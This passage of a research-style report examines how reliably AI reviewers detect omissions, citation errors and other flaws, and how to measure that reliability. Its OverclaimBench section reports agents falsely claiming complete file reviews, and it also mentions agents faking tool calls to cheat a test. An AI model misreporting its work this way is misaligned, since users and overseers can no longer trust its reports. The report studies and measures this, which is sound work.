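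Six models then looked for errors with the picture available to them. They caught 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the invented details. People also had more trouble with omissions than with contradictions. Among readers who each judged one passage, 39.4% of those given an omission reported an error, compared with 69.0% of those given a contradiction. Some of the 39.4% may have been objecting to something else, since 15.5% of readers reported errors in sound passages.

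Better prompts raise the rate for omissions, as the comparison of general and list prompts showed, but repeating the same review helps much less. Park and colleagues made five separate calls for each of 50 passages with an omission, and the average call caught 28.4% of them. If each omission had that chance of being caught on every call, the share caught at least once would be

1 − (1 − 0.284)⁵ ≈ 81%.

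The actual share was 42%, so the calls kept missing the same omissions. Five reviews that find no omissions are therefore much weaker evidence of completeness than five independent checks would be. Every call caught every contradiction.

Song's planted omissions were harder still, and none of the four kinds of review by Claude found more than 20% of them.

A missing step is not always a fault, because writers leave out premises they expect readers to supply. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of their readers may have considered the removed step too obvious to mention.

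Models can miss an omission even when given the complete original. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy. According to a summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, models detected inserted text with an F1 of 86.2% to 99.5%, depending on the type of document, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% for removed text. Omissions were harder to detect in documents that had fewer of them.

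The proposed explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each part of its input to the others, has nothing to work with where text has been removed. In support of this, *AbsenceBench* found that models did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. An ordinary file-comparison program would find every deletion, so a model is the wrong tool for checking only whether two versions have the same words. A model becomes useful for checking whether a report conveys the substance of its sources in different words, which is harder for an ordinary program.

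For that case, the reviewer can turn one search for anything missing into many small searches for something specific:

1. Before reading the draft, list what it should contain, using the request and the sources.
2. For each item, quote the sentence in the draft that covers it, or write "absent".
3. Decide which of the absent items matter to the reader.

In one example from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a model that judged a clinical note as a whole passed it, but a fact-by-fact check found a missing fact. A physician who did not know the check's result agreed that the fact was missing. But if the reviewer leaves a precedent off the list because it doesn't know the precedent exists, the search in step 2 can't find the gap.

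Knowing what to expect may also explain why physicians in an earlier study by Biro and others, unlike Park and colleagues' readers, caught omissions in notes about as often as other errors. Physicians know what a clinical note normally contains, but few people have a similar list for moral arguments about pictures. This explanation is only a guess, because no experiment has compared the two groups on the same texts.

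### Whether a source exists and supports the claim

Song's paper on fresh-session review had reference errors that its first reviewer missed. One session wrote the draft, and a separate session reviewed it and found 15 errors, two of them critical inconsistencies between the abstract and the results. A later session that focused on the references found 10 more. Three of the 15 bibliography entries had invented co-authors, four had wrong initials, and three works cited in the text had no entry. The first reviewer had checked the numbers, logic and structure, but Song reports that it did not check whether the authors were real.

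This is an anecdote about one paper, and the two reviews differed in both their assignment and their text, since the later session read a corrected draft. The first published version still credited Tsui's study with finding that the blind spot grows from 45.2% to 79.2% as tasks get more complex. Tsui's paper is real but doesn't contain those figures. Song removed them in the second version, after checking every citation against its source.

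Checking that a paper exists and has the right authors would not have caught the false figures. A reviewer has to answer three questions about each citation, and each needs more material than the one before:

1. Does the source exist? A database or a working link may be enough to settle this.
2. Do the details match? The title, authors, year and page must all belong to the same source.
3. Does the passage support the claim? Someone has to open the source, find the passage and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

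In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) split citation checking into more steps for a system that writes mathematical proofs. Their checker tests whether the link works, the title and authors match, the cited theorem appears at the stated place, the wording is the same, and the proof meets all of the theorem's conditions. The last test matters because a theorem can be real and correctly quoted but not apply to the case.

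The researchers added these tests after finding that a "high percentage" of citations by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were faulty in some way, though they give no figure. They also found that a single agent doing every kind of check divided its attention among too many tasks and missed critical issues. When they removed the citation check in a trial, a key step in one proof relied on a theorem found only in unpublished notes, which readers could not have consulted.

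### A test on legal citations

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how well models answer these questions about American court cases. Their benchmark has 1,300 excerpts. A thousand come from appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and the researchers planted citation errors in half of these. The other 300 are models' statements of what a case decided, which the researchers checked by hand.

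They tested six systems on 390 of the excerpts, giving each one search tools and access to CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 had the best F1, 68.8%, with a precision of 76.1% and a recall of 62.8%. GPT-5 had the best recall, 84.4%, but its precision was only 40.8%. For every 100 errors in the excerpts, GPT-5 would find about 84 and raise about 120 false alarms, while Claude Code would find about 63 and raise about 20. A court clerk with time to check each flagged passage might reasonably prefer GPT-5, despite its F1 of 55.0%.

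Recall depended heavily on the type of error:

| Error in the citation | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| The quotation has altered words | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| The case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

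In Liu and colleagues' results, five of the six systems caught wrong page numbers least often, which does not fully support their conclusion that misrepresented content is the hardest error to detect. Misrepresented content is probably still the more serious problem, because a misrepresented ruling can change the outcome of a case, whereas a wrong page number wastes a reader's time.

The perfect scores for non-existent cases may also overstate how well systems detect invented citations. The researchers created those citations using series of law reports that don't exist, so a system could reject them without searching for the case. A model that invents a citation normally uses a real series and a plausible number.

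The systems had trouble with page numbers partly because they lacked access to the information, a problem that more capable models would not fix. Of the opinions they retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbering, which lawyers often have to pay a commercial database to get.

Missing records also cause false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener look-up does not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 elsewhere, for example in other opinions that cited the same case, and left 33 undecided. Reviewers should therefore report "not found" separately from "does not exist" and name the places they searched.

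Checkers for scientific references have the same weakness. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them and found them useful for early warnings, but they sometimes misread the reference list, lacked publication details, searched databases with gaps, or gave inconsistent results. *CiteAudit* (2026) tries to reduce such failures by dividing the job among several agents, which extract the reference, look it up, search the web and scholarly databases, and judge the evidence. It reports better overall results than existing tools.

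*HALLMARK* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero found invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 after peer review. The organisers of ICLR 2026 ran an automatic reference checker on submissions and rejected papers with confirmed invented citations, but reported a significant rate of false alarms. Because only about one paper in a hundred is affected, many of the flagged authors will be honest, so a person needs to confirm each finding before anyone acts on it.

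In the legal test, GPT-5 also missed errors because it ran out of steps before verifying the citation. Liu and colleagues allowed 30 steps per excerpt, and running out accounted for 36.7% of the missed errors they examined. A user who sees only a list of findings can't tell whether the agent checked the citations that aren't on it.

### How often agents leave files unread

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, from September 2026, measured this problem with OverclaimBench, a suite of five file-review tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a review of computing infrastructure, a release check on a payments service, a review of mathematical proofs, and a planning brief for a software team. Each task has a collection of 100 to 519 files with one to four planted defects. The defects include a fraud alarm with its response switched off and a nightly backup that reports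 success although its remote copy has been failing for weeks.

The researchers ran 12 models up to 20 times on each task, for a total of 1,140 runs (Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks about code). The eight proprietary models could have fit any whole collection in their input, so they did not leave files unread for lack of space.

To establish what an agent had read, the researchers ignored its own account and used the record of its tool calls, which contains each command and the text that came back:

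1. For each file, a program lists the lines that appear in no other file of the collection.
2. It searches everything the tools returned to the agent, or to any helper agent, for those lines.
3. If at least one of a file's unique lines appears, the file counts as opened. A file name in a directory listing does not count.
4. For each planted defect, the program separately checks whether every line needed to recognise it appeared.

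The third rule is very lenient, since an agent gets credit for a file after seeing one line of it. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each incomplete run's final report with the list of unopened files. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or did not disclose the gap (27.5%). The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

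The model's judgments of the reports were fairly stable. The researchers repeated them eight times for each incomplete run, and all eight agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a report contained a false claim of a complete review or only omitted that the review was incomplete, and both count as misleading.

In the worst example the researchers describe, Claude Sonnet 5 had 240 proofs to review, three of them faulty. It opened one proof, reported that it had read all 240 in full, and found none of the faulty ones.

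| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| It falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| It did not disclose the gap | 213 | 42.0% |
| It admitted the gap | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects more often than agents that opened every file (58.2% against 32.4%). Unread files probably explain the difference, because agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not.

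Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but many of these runs were proof reviews, where defects were especially hard to find. These agents' users at least knew that the review was incomplete and could finish it or ask for another.

The researchers chose large collections with scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. An agent reviewing a single ten-page report would presumably do better than these figures suggest. But a report with 80 cited sources is similar to a folder of 80 files, and a user who asks an agent to check all the citations could easily run into the same problem.

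### Requiring helper agents

One possible remedy is to divide the reading among subagents. A second experiment tested this with three Claude and three GPT models on the same tasks. In half of the 1,200 runs, the agent had to delegate substantial parts of the work to subagents, and in the other half it had to do everything itself.

| Result | No subagents | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
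| Average share of unique lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among the incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation reduced the total number of misleading reports from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete, although the last row might suggest that it made the agents less honest. The remaining incomplete reviews were no easier to recognise from their reports, nearly all of which failed to disclose the gap.

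Delegation also adds a step where errors can enter. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on its subagents' claims without verifying them. In one of the better runs, Claude Fable 5 divided 221 files among six subagents, checked all their serious findings against the code, and found all four planted defects. Checking findings this way helps catch false alarms, but it can't reveal defects that the subagents never reported.

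### What a coverage record can establish

A list of findings partly documents itself, because each finding points to a place that someone can inspect. A clean review contains nothing to inspect. "No errors found" can mean that the text is sound, that the reviewer missed its errors, or that the reviewer didn't read it, and a coverage record can rule out the last of these. For a report with sources, a useful record would include:

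- the files and sources that the reviewer opened, and how much of each it read;
- the searches it ran and the databases it used;
- the claims and citations it did not check, with the reason.

The software that runs the reviewer should produce the first two items from the tool calls, because if the reviewer writes them itself, they are just another claim about its own work. The software also has to keep the record where the agent can't alter it. OverclaimBench cites an investigation in which the evaluation group METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 records of agents trying to cheat a test.

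The record should state how much text was read as well as how many files were opened. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the unique lines. A partial reading can be enough, as in one run where GPT-5.6 Sol found all three faulty proofs after reading 57% of the lines, but the user can't know in advance which lines matter.

Even a complete record can't show that the reviewer checked what it read. OverclaimBench gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual approval. In the runs that approved the proof, the model silently corrected the faulty step when restating it, then found nothing wrong. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The researchers suspect that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the words in the file.

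A reviewer could be required to copy each step word for word before judging it, so that a program can compare the copy with the file. The researchers didn't test this. The comparison would expose a correction the reviewer silently made while copying, but the reviewer could still copy a step accurately and misjudge it.

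## How the reliability of a review is measured

A coverage record shows what a reviewer read, but not how well it judged the text. To measure that, testers need either texts whose errors they already know or people who can judge the reviewer's findings. The results depend heavily on how testers choose the texts, match findings to errors and count those that don't match.

### Planted errors, natural errors and expert judgments

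Testers who plant the errors know where each one is and can calculate recall. They also need untouched control passages to measure the reviewer's false-alarm rate, the share of sound passages it flags.

Someone has to check both the sound passages and those with planted errors. In their test on moral reasoning, Park and colleagues had a model screen each sound passage for errors before two people checked it again. After errors were planted, two people confirmed that the intended error was present in 95.8% of cases and found an unintended extra error in 3.3%. Using a model to plant errors is risky without such checks. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) used a model to alter passages subtly while leaving their citations unchanged, but the model did not reliably pick out the claim that the citation was meant to support. If the model alters a different claim, the citation is still sound, and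 a reviewer that correctly accepts it is marked wrong.

Planted errors can also be cruder than natural ones. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, one planted error changed "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods", an exaggeration few authors would make by accident. The two models in that study still missed most of the planted errors, so crude errors are not always easy to catch. But in Tsui's experiments, models corrected most planted errors in a user's message, while small models caught at most about a tenth of their own natural errors. High recall on planted errors is therefore weak evidence of high recall on natural ones.

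The alternative is to have people label the errors in ordinary texts. These errors are realistic, but there may be very few of them, and the labels may be incomplete or disputed. The hand audit of the ScientistCrew papers found only five overreaching sentences, so each one a reviewer catches raises its recall by 20 percentage points. Labels can also be too coarse. The labels Song used from the ReaLMistake collection recorded only whether each of its 900 answers contained an error, so a reviewer could get credit for rejecting a faulty answer for the wrong reason.

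Software researchers have combined the two designs. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Briand and others collected real defects from four requirements documents. Some dated from the writing of the documents, and others were found later in development. The researchers put 15 to 29 of these defects back into each document before professionals inspected it. The same method could work for AI-written reports if developers kept a record of the errors that people had corrected in earlier drafts. The record would still leave out any errors that nobody had noticed.

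Testers can also ask experts to judge whether each error the reviewer reports is real. This measures precision better than a fixed list of errors does, because the experts can accept a real error that isn't on the list. It can't measure recall, because the experts see only what the reviewer reported.

### When experts say nothing

Experts' comments are a poor substitute for explicit judgments, because experts may leave a finding unmentioned for many reasons. Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a system that drafts reviews of grant applications. Reviewers from a foundation read its drafts on 35 applications and then wrote their own scores and comments. A language model compared 1,584 claims in the drafts with those comments:

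| The expert's comment | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the claim | 811 | 51.2% |
| Disputed the claim | 295 | 18.6% |
| Did not mention it | 478 | 30.2% |

Even if the model matched every claim correctly, the comments show only that the experts would have accepted between 51.2% and 81.4% of the claims. The higher figure counts claims the experts didn't mention as accepted. Leaving those claims out gives 73.3%. Neither 81.4% nor 73.3% is a safe estimate of precision, because an expert might not mention a claim if it is obviously true, if it is trivial, or if they never checked it.

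Testers can avoid most of this uncertainty by requiring a verdict on every finding, with "cannot tell" as one of the options.

### Matching findings to known errors

A test with known errors also needs a way to decide whether a finding describes one of them. Song's matching program, for example, credits any finding that names the right line. If line 40 of a tutorial contained a planted false date, a reviewer that only complained that the line was hard to read would get credit for finding the false date.

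A stricter program could also require the descriptions to share keywords, but it would reject correct findings that use different words. It is safer to have a program propose matches and a person confirm them, or at least a random sample of them.

A test can also rank the better reviewer lower, because genuine errors that nobody listed count as false alarms. Suppose a text has five planted errors and five genuine ones that nobody listed. A reviewer that finds all ten has a measured precision of 50%, while one that finds only the planted errors has a measured precision of 100%. Both have a measured recall of 100%, so the less useful reviewer gets the higher F1.

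Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, shows how much the matching rule matters. The study compared AI reviews of 48 machine-learning papers with 670 concerns from the official review records. Two concerns match exactly if fixing either one would also fix the other. They match partially if this works in only one direction, and they are merely related if they cover a similar topic but different defects. In a sample of the results, recall depended on which matches counted:

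| Matches that count | Recall |
|---|---|
| Exact only | 14.6% |
| Exact and partial | 32.8% |
| Exact, partial and related | 40.8% |

All three rows use the same AI reviews, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without its matching rule. Jin's measure counts both exact and partial matches. The most common matching mistake, 59% of all mistakes, was overlooking extra demands in one of the two concerns being compared. For example, a human reviewer asks for more benchmarks, while the AI asks for more benchmarks, statistical tests and error analysis. Adding benchmarks would satisfy only the human reviewer, so the match is partial.

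On accepted papers, between 42% and 83% of the AI systems' concerns matched nothing in the official record. An unmatched concern is not necessarily a false alarm. Two people examined 200 unmatched concerns from a different AI system, and their judgments suggest that many were legitimate.

### Agreement and kappa

Jin had a language model check 191 proposed matches twice. The two runs agreed on 96.9% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.918 for the verdict on each match. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

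κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement. The chance share, pₑ, is how often two raters would agree if each used every label as often as they actually did, but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If the 96.9% refers to the same verdicts, chance agreement was about 62%, since (0.969 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.918.

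Agreement between runs does not show that the labels are accurate, because a model that misreads a concern in one run is likely to misread it the same way in the next. Jin reports that only 88.5% of the match labels on this held-out set were correct after verification.

Kappa can also be low when raters agree on almost everything. Suppose two raters judge 100 findings and each accepts 95. They both accept 91 and both reject 1, so they agree on 92. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16. This low figure reflects how rarely the raters agree about which findings are wrong, but it would be misleading without the 92%. Testers should report both kappa and the percentage agreement, along with the number of items in each category.

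Two raters can also agree because one has influenced the other. Varapaev and colleagues compared their system's scores with 105 reviews that experts had written before the system existed, and found a kappa of 0.29. When the foundation's reviewers had read the system's drafts before scoring, kappa was 0.58. Both figures use a version of kappa that penalises large differences in score more than small ones. The drafts may have drawn the reviewers' attention to good evidence, or simply moved their scores closer to the system's. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the first uses total scores for whole applications and the second uses scores on individual criteria. To measure the drafts' influence, researchers would have to choose at random which reviewers see a draft.

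### Sound texts that look like errors

A false-alarm rate depends on which sound texts the testers include. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) examines the texts that four fallacy benchmarks label as free of fallacies. Two people classified 183 of these texts. Of these, 95 were arguments that used none of the reasoning patterns behind the fallacies, and 85 were not arguments, such as questions and off-topic remarks. Only 3 were sound arguments that used the same pattern as a fallacy.

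An appeal to authority on climate change is fallacious if it cites a talk-show host but sound if it cites a climatologist. A reviewer that objects to every appeal to authority would raise few false alarms on a benchmark that contains almost no sound appeals.

One agreement figure may not be enough to judge reliability, as this coding shows. The two coders agreed on 86.3% of the texts overall, with a kappa of 0.74. On the rare category that mattered most, sound arguments that follow the pattern of a fallacy, a separate measure of agreement was only 0.50 out of 1. The coders settled their differences by discussion.

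Singh and colleagues then created the missing texts. They started with fallacious comments from CoCoLoFa, a benchmark of comments on news articles. For each one, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a new argument on the same topic that used the same pattern correctly. A small classifier trained on CoCoLoFa flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's own sound texts as fallacious, but 58.9% of these new arguments.

The classifier might have been reacting to machine-written prose instead of the pattern. To test this, the researchers also had Gemini write a control argument for each original comment, with similar length and style and on the same topic but with a different pattern. If the writing style were the cause, the classifier would give both new arguments the original fallacy's label about equally often.

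The classifier gave the original label to the arguments with the same pattern 40.9 percentage points more often. It gave that label to only 0.4% of the controls, and labelled 85.9% of them with the fallacy matching the pattern they did use. It had learned to recognise patterns of argument but not to judge whether an argument used its pattern correctly.

The 58.9% would be inflated if many of the new arguments were faulty. Three people who had not seen the classifier's results checked a sample of 72 and confirmed 67 as sound. The classifier flagged 30 (56.6%) of the 53 confirmed arguments that came from CoCoLoFa, so faulty arguments explain little of the 58.9%. A separate panel confirmed only 31 of 40 controls as sound, so the controls are useful for comparing labels but not for measuring false alarms.

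The gap was smaller for the three language models in the study, none of which had special training on the benchmark:

| Model | Flagged, benchmark's own sound texts | Flagged, sound arguments with a fallacy's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

The language models had to name a type of fallacy or answer "none", without reasoning first. When asked only whether the argument contained a fallacy, all three models flagged fewer of the new arguments than of the benchmark's own sound texts. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on the question as well as the texts. Singh and colleagues warn against treating 58.9% as the false-alarm rate in ordinary use, and it is an even worse estimate for a language model that can reason before answering.

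The study tested eight types of fallacy: appeals to authority, majority, nature, tradition and worse problems, plus false dilemma, hasty generalisation and slippery slope. Hasty generalisation is the closest to an overstrong claim, since it draws a broad conclusion from too small or unrepresentative a sample. The study did not test circular reasoning, so it provides no false-alarm rate for reviewers that look for circular justifications. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) provides other evidence that models over-report faults in reasoning. The models it tested, which are now old, often labelled logically sound sentences as fallacious, and reasoning models tended to do so more than models such as DeepSeek V3.

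Tests for the faults in this report should also include sound passages that resemble those faults. A test for overstrong claims should include bold claims with strong evidence. A test for circularity should include valid deductions and loops with independent support. A test for unclear scope could include sentences such as "All reports were not checked" in a context that makes the intended reading obvious. A reviewer that reacts only to bold wording, loops, or the words "all" and "not" would raise false alarms on these passages, which a test without them would not reveal.

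### How many flags are right

Even an accurate false-alarm rate doesn't tell users how many of a reviewer's flags will be right. As with the rare loops in argument graphs, that also depends on how common errors are. In general, precision is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of arguments with an error, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. If a reviewer of written arguments matched the 97% recall and 9.8% false-alarm rate that Bąba and Chudziak measured on graphs, and 5% of the arguments contained an error, its precision would be

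0.0485 / (0.0485 + 0.0931) ≈ 34%.

Users can also calculate how many errors remain among the arguments that the reviewer did not flag. According to *Auditing the Judge* (2026), this share is

π(1 − r) / (1 − b),

where b is the share of all arguments that go to a person for checking. Here b is 0.0485 + 0.0931 = 14.16%, so the result is 0.05 × 0.03 / 0.8584 ≈ 0.17%. With the same reviewer and different error rates, the figures change as follows:

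| Arguments with an error | Flags that are right | Errors among unflagged arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.17% |
| 20% | 71% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 91% | 3.2% |

In a test where half of the passages contain planted errors, nine flags in ten could be right, but only one in three would be right in actual use, where errors are rarer. For this reason, *Auditing the Judge* recommends comparing methods on the same set of texts rather than across sets with different error rates.

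If 5% of arguments contain errors, catching every error would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 34% to 35%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 51%. Developers who want users to keep reading the flags would therefore gain more by reducing false alarms than by catching the last 3% of errors.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

In ordinary use, nobody knows how many errors a text contains. Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, offers an estimate from two separate reviews. If the first finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m are in both lists, the estimated total is

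N = n₁n₂ / m.

If the reviewers find errors independently, the second should find the same share of the errors the first found as it does of all errors, so m / n₁ = n₂ / N. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method requires a record of which errors each inspector found alone and which both found, not just the totals.

Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many defects their inspections missed. Takamatsu and colleagues note that the first such study covered 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects. Song's planted errors allow a check. A fresh session of Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in both lists, so the estimate is

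56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102.

Song's texts contained 150 planted errors. The two reviewers together found 85 of them, so 65 remained, but their results would suggest that only about 17 did. When reviewers miss the same errors, the estimate of how many remain is too low.

The reviewers were far from independent. GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors that Claude had found (62.5%), but only 29 of the 94 that Claude had missed (30.9%). A common correction for small samples, the Chapman estimate, does not help:

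(56 + 1)(64 + 1) / (35 + 1) − 1 ≈ 102.

False alarms have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. Suppose each reviewer had also raised 20 false alarms, none of them shared, and nobody had removed them. The estimate would be 76 × 84 / 35 ≈ 182, well above 150. Ecologists have the same problem when a misread genetic sample creates a "ghost" animal that they never capture again.

Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect on a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They estimated how often files in the proof used statements from other files, using two lists of these uses. One was a complete index, and the other came from a simple text search with a precision of 81.8%. The estimate was 1.22 times the true number, or 1 / 0.818, which follows from the formula whenever one list is complete and correct. The text search found only 16.1% of the uses, but its low recall did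 not affect the estimate.

The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different things. If one checks only calculations and the other only citations, they will share almost no findings, however few errors remain. A small overlap also makes the estimate unstable. If the reviewers list 10 and 12 errors, the estimated total is 60 if they share two errors and 40 if they share three.

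Comparing the confirmed errors found by two general reviewers is most useful as a warning. If the reviewers found few of the same errors, the text probably needs more checking. If they found mostly the same errors, the text may have few left, or both reviewers may be missing the same kinds of error.

### Designing a sound trial

To test whether a different model finds errors that another review by the generator would miss, a developer should compare two reviews by fresh sessions of the generator, two by the other model, and one of each. Song also recommends varying the generator, the reviewer and the context independently. Each model would then review its own texts and the other's, with and without the original conversation.

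All the combinations need the same number of calls, the same instructions and the same source material. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found that studies of self-correction often made unfair comparisons. Some, for instance, let a model use a search engine to correct an answer but not to write the first one. A reviewer with web access has the same advantage over one without it. One model may also write much more than another in the same number of calls, so testers should record the tokens used. Song could do this only for the Gemini reviewers.

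Each review needs several runs. Claude's fresh sessions found 56 planted errors in one run and 29 in another, so a single run could favour either side by luck. But three reviews of 150 errors do not amount to 450 independent tests, because a hard error tends to stay hard. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* allows for this by grouping its results by error. As a rough guide to size, measuring a recall of about 50% to within 5 percentage points takes

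1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

independent errors, and more if errors in the same text tend to be found or missed together. Small differences between reviewers would require larger trials still.

Raters should judge the findings without knowing which reviewer produced them. Hiding the name may not be enough, because models have recognisable styles and raters can respond to tone. In Park and colleagues' experiment, confident wording lowered readers' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. A program could put all findings into one plain format and shuffle them, as long as it doesn't change their meaning. At least two raters should judge each finding before seeing anyone else's verdict. Testers can check the raters' attention by including a few items with known answers. Singh and colleagues hid eight fallacies among the arguments that their three raters judged.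 Two raters caught seven and the third caught six.

The developer should keep the raw output of every session, including failed ones, with the exact prompt, the model's name and the time. Song withdrew the claim that a fresh session beats self-review after finding that one run's records might not be unedited model output. The surviving records don't show which prompts the Claude sessions received. GPT-5.4 ran in a program that could read files in its working directory, and nobody recorded which directory it was. None of its findings mentioned the list of planted errors, but it could still have had access to it. That list should be kept where the reviewer can't read it.

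The developer should also decide in advance how to match findings, how to treat failed sessions and which comparison matters most. Deciding in advance makes it harder to choose, even unintentionally, the rule that gives the most favorable result. For the check on ReaLMistake, Song saved the analysis plan in a version-controlled repository before calculating the results.

The test texts must be new to both the reviewer and the people who wrote its instructions. ScientistCrew's revised auditor was not tested this way, because its developers had already read the human labels for the five papers. A better test would use texts that the developers had set aside unread, drawn from the kind of work the reviewer will check, such as policy reports. People should also label a random sample to estimate how common errors are. Without that estimate, no one can predict, even from a careful trial, how many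 of the reviewer's flags will be right.
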